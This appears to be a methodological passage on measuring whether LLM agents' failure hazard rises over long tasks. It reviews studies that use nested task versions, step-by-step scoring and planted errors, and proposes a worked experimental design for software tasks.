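The experimenter divides a long task into stages with a test at the end of each, so that the one-hour version is exactly the first hour of the two-hour version. The agent then makes several runs at every version. In the frailty model, taking logarithms twice turns a task's success probability p at length t into a straight line:

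ln(−ln p) = a constant for that task + k × ln t

A task's frailty only moves its line up or down, so the slope gives k whatever the spread of frailties.

The analyst has to find each task's slope before averaging. Averaging the pass rates first would pool easy and hard tasks again, which would make a constant hazard appear to fall.

Two things can spoil the design. An agent may break something in the first hour and repair it in the second, which makes it fail the short version and pass the long one. An agent that knows the job is long may work differently from the start, so the first hour of a long run doesn't match the short version.

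Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, came close to this design with very simple tasks. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to repeat one operation N times without tools. The operations were shifting each letter of a string along an alphabet, adding numbers digit by digit, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators (symbols from quantum mechanics with a short multiplication table). They typically used about 100 fresh problems at each length and counted an answer as correct only if every symbol was right.

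A rising error rate per step fitted clearly better than a constant one on all 19 combinations of model and task. With a constant rate, the gap between the lengths at which a model succeeds 80% and 20% of the time is 2.0 times its 50% length. The measured ratios ran from 0.61 to 1.55, which correspond to Weibull shapes from about 3.1 down to 1.3, while a constant rate has a shape of 1. Differences in difficulty between problems of the same length can't explain this, because mixing easy and hard problems lowers the shape.

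However, scoring only whole answers doesn't show where in the string the errors fell. A model might make more mistakes late in a long string, or it might make more mistakes everywhere because the string is long. The formula Hou and colleagues adopt describes the second case, with one error rate that applies to the whole string and grows with N. To tell the two cases apart, they would have had to check whether the first ten letters of a 100-letter string are all correct as often as a ten-letter string is.

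They also split the Pauli problems into pieces, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% length from about 80 symbols to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Splitting would help under either explanation, since each piece is both shorter and free of earlier errors.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is less conclusive. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks from six families, and measured each task's length by a reference solution instead of by the model's own actions. Within families, success was lower on longer tasks, but the paper cautions that this doesn't prove length causes failure. Two tasks from one family can differ in difficulty for other reasons. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) built families of increasingly long tasks in four domains and collected more than 3,100 runs. Planning and memory failures came to dominate as the tasks grew longer. If long tasks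 fail for different reasons than short ones, a single shape k may be too simple a description.

### Scoring every step

Nested versions need separate runs for each length, but step-by-step scoring covers every length in one long run. The experimenter records the step at which each run first goes wrong and can then calculate the hazard at every step directly.

Pooling easy and hard tasks still makes this hazard fall, even if it is constant within each task. To remove this effect, the analyst needs several runs of each task and a hazard model with a separate term for each task's difficulty. With only one run per task, each run gets its own term. Because a failed run always fails at its last recorded step, the model will then estimate a rising hazard even if the true hazard is constant or falling.

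Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, show how much a pooled curve can hide. In their 84,540 runs, an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps and end the run, or wait for a larger one. They varied the agent's persona, whether it saw what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself first, giving 64 conditions for each of eight models. Their survival analysis treats the first claim of the small reward as the event. Because the rules allow claiming, the hazard measures how readily agents give in, not how often they fail at a task.

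In the pooled data, 6.2% of agents claimed at the first step, and the rest had an average risk of claiming of about 0.7% per step. But the risk was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, spiked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1, and had two peaks for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. Of the 13,780 claims whose stated reasons the study classified, 15 came from GPT-4o-mini and 4,545 from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Telling an agent to play a child instead of an adult multiplied its odds of claiming at a given step by 8.65.

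Some of the pooled fall is therefore real, because several models spike early, and some comes from high-risk combinations dropping out first. The study's regression adjusts for model and condition, but it assumes the same pattern over the steps for all models and has no frailty term for the remaining differences.

Step scoring can also mislead if late steps differ from early ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 20 versions of a 400-record ledger to process one record at a time. At each step the model had to update a counter, copy and add some values, and say whether it had seen the record's code before.

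| Part of the task | Errors before step 200 | Errors after step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a repeated code, up to the first such error | 7 in 3,713 steps (0.19%) | 12 in 1,063 steps (1.1%) |
| Updating the counter | none | none |

Copying and adding had a roughly steady error rate of 0.37 to 0.49% per step. A second machine gave nearly the same results for the repeated codes, where the error rate rose from 0.16% to 1.1%. Frailty can't produce this rise, because it lowers the pooled hazard.

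The rise doesn't mean the same job gets harder with time. Codes repeated after 150 or 300 steps could only appear late in the ledger, and the model missed many of them. For codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, it missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. The other late errors were false alarms on new codes, which rose from 1 in 3,860 to 39 in 3,740. The false alarms could come from elapsed time, a longer context or the growing number of codes to remember, and the experiment can't separate the three.

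With real agents, it is unclear what to count as a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can stretch a task that needs twenty operations to eighty, so the step count is partly a result of the errors. In its running example, only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the conversation. For software work, an experimenter would do better to score finished stages than individual actions.

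### Planting errors

A failed run doesn't show whether the agent met an unusually hard step or made an ordinary mistake that it then couldn't repair. An experimenter can tell these apart by inserting the same mistake at the same point in many runs and comparing those runs with ones that have a correct history. The remaining work is equally hard in both groups, so any difference in success comes from the mistake and how well the agent recovers from it.

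Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on running sums of different lengths. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 words a number. At each turn it gets a word and has to add that word's number to the total. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

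Accuracy on individual turns also fell as runs went on. Sinha and colleagues mark a turn as correct if it updates the previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong. The average therefore includes runs that have already failed, so its decline isn't a hazard.

They then replaced the model's past answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reason before answering showed no such drop, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

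The hazard is calculated only from runs that haven't failed yet, so the relevant runs here are those with a perfect history. In these runs, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which indicates a rising hazard, while the largest models stayed close to perfect. A model's tendency to repeat its own errors can raise the hazard only in tasks where an early error doesn't immediately count as failure but makes later errors more likely. Software tasks are often like this.

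Serval added 10 to the counter in the model's history once, at or soon after step 100. All 20 runs continued from the wrong count, and none had corrected it 20 steps later. When each later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. The task told the model to continue from its previous value, so it was partly following instructions when it carried the error forward. The results show that recovery can depend on whether the agent's environment reveals the mistake.

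Planted errors can also differ from natural ones. If the experimenter changes an answer but leaves the correct reasoning before it, the agent faces a contradiction that it would rarely create itself. To avoid this, Sinha and colleagues tried using a program to write flawed reasoning. The models still did worse after errors, but the researchers concluded that a fully controlled version was impractical.

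### From letter strings to software

These experiments show that a failure rate can rise within a task even when every step is easy. They give little idea of how much it rises in software work, where agents have tests, can undo changes and can often reach the goal by several correct routes. An agent with a command line would solve most of Hou and colleagues' problems by writing a short script. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

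The results also depend on the model. Serval's come from a small model with its reasoning switched off. Reasoning removed the effect of past errors in the running-sum task, but not the sharp drop with length that Hou and colleagues found. GPT-5, a reasoning model, correctly shifted strings of about 167 letters half the time, and a constant error rate still fitted its results clearly worse.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) resembled agents repeating their own mistakes. These judgements are subjective, and a sample containing only failures can't show how often agents fail.

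### A worked design

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of about two hours. An experimenter could take 30 four-hour software tasks from 30 different families, give each one tests at 30 minutes, one hour and two hours as well as at the end, and run the agent ten times on each of the four versions. That makes 1,200 runs. For a task whose two-hour version the agent passes half the time, the pass rates would look like this:

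| Hazard within the task | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.7) | 77% | 65% | 50% | 32% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 96% | 84% | 50% | 6% |

If hazards are constant and vary between tasks enough to produce METR's curve with β = 1, chance differences between runs give k a standard error of about 0.07. The shape k probably also varies between tasks, and if its standard deviation is 0.5, the standard error rises to about 0.12. An average k above roughly 1.25 would then indicate a rising hazard, one below 0.75 would indicate a falling hazard, and anything between would be compatible with a constant hazard. If the results are inconclusive, adding tasks would help more than adding runs.

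Several people should work through each four-hour task and note when they reach each test. Someone who is slow throughout lengthens all four versions in proportion, which leaves the slope unchanged. The experimenter can also use pilot runs to drop tasks that the agent always passes or always fails. This would bias Zhao's method for repeated runs. It does no harm here because each task is compared only with itself, as long as the pilot runs stay out of the analysis.

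In the four-hour runs, the agent should submit its work at each stage so that it can be graded with the same tests as the shorter versions. If the agent passes the one-hour test less often during a four-hour run than on the one-hour version, the longer job makes even the early work harder. Comparing separate versions would then overstate the rise, and the analyst should calculate k from the stages of the four-hour runs.

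Another 600 runs could show why the hazard rises, if it does. In 300 of them, a fresh agent starts from a correct solution to the first two hours. In the other 300, the same solution contains one plausible mistake, such as a misread file format. For the task with k = 2 in the table, an agent that has reached the two-hour mark without failing finishes 12.5% of the time. A fresh agent starting from correct work would finish about 50% of the time if the first agent's accumulated errors and history caused the whole rise, and about 12.5% if the rise came only from the second half of the task being harder. The fresh agent would also have to learn unfamiliar code, so a low figure is less conclusive than a high one. Comparing the two sets of runs shows how much the planted mistake lowers the success rate, and the experimenter can count how often the agent finds and fixes it.

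The 1,800 runs are about as many as METR uses to test one agent, with eight attempts at each of 228 tasks. Writing the tasks and timing people would be harder, especially for the strongest agents. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the longest version of a task would take a person 32 hours, and timing three people on that version of all 30 tasks would take about 2,900 hours of professional work.
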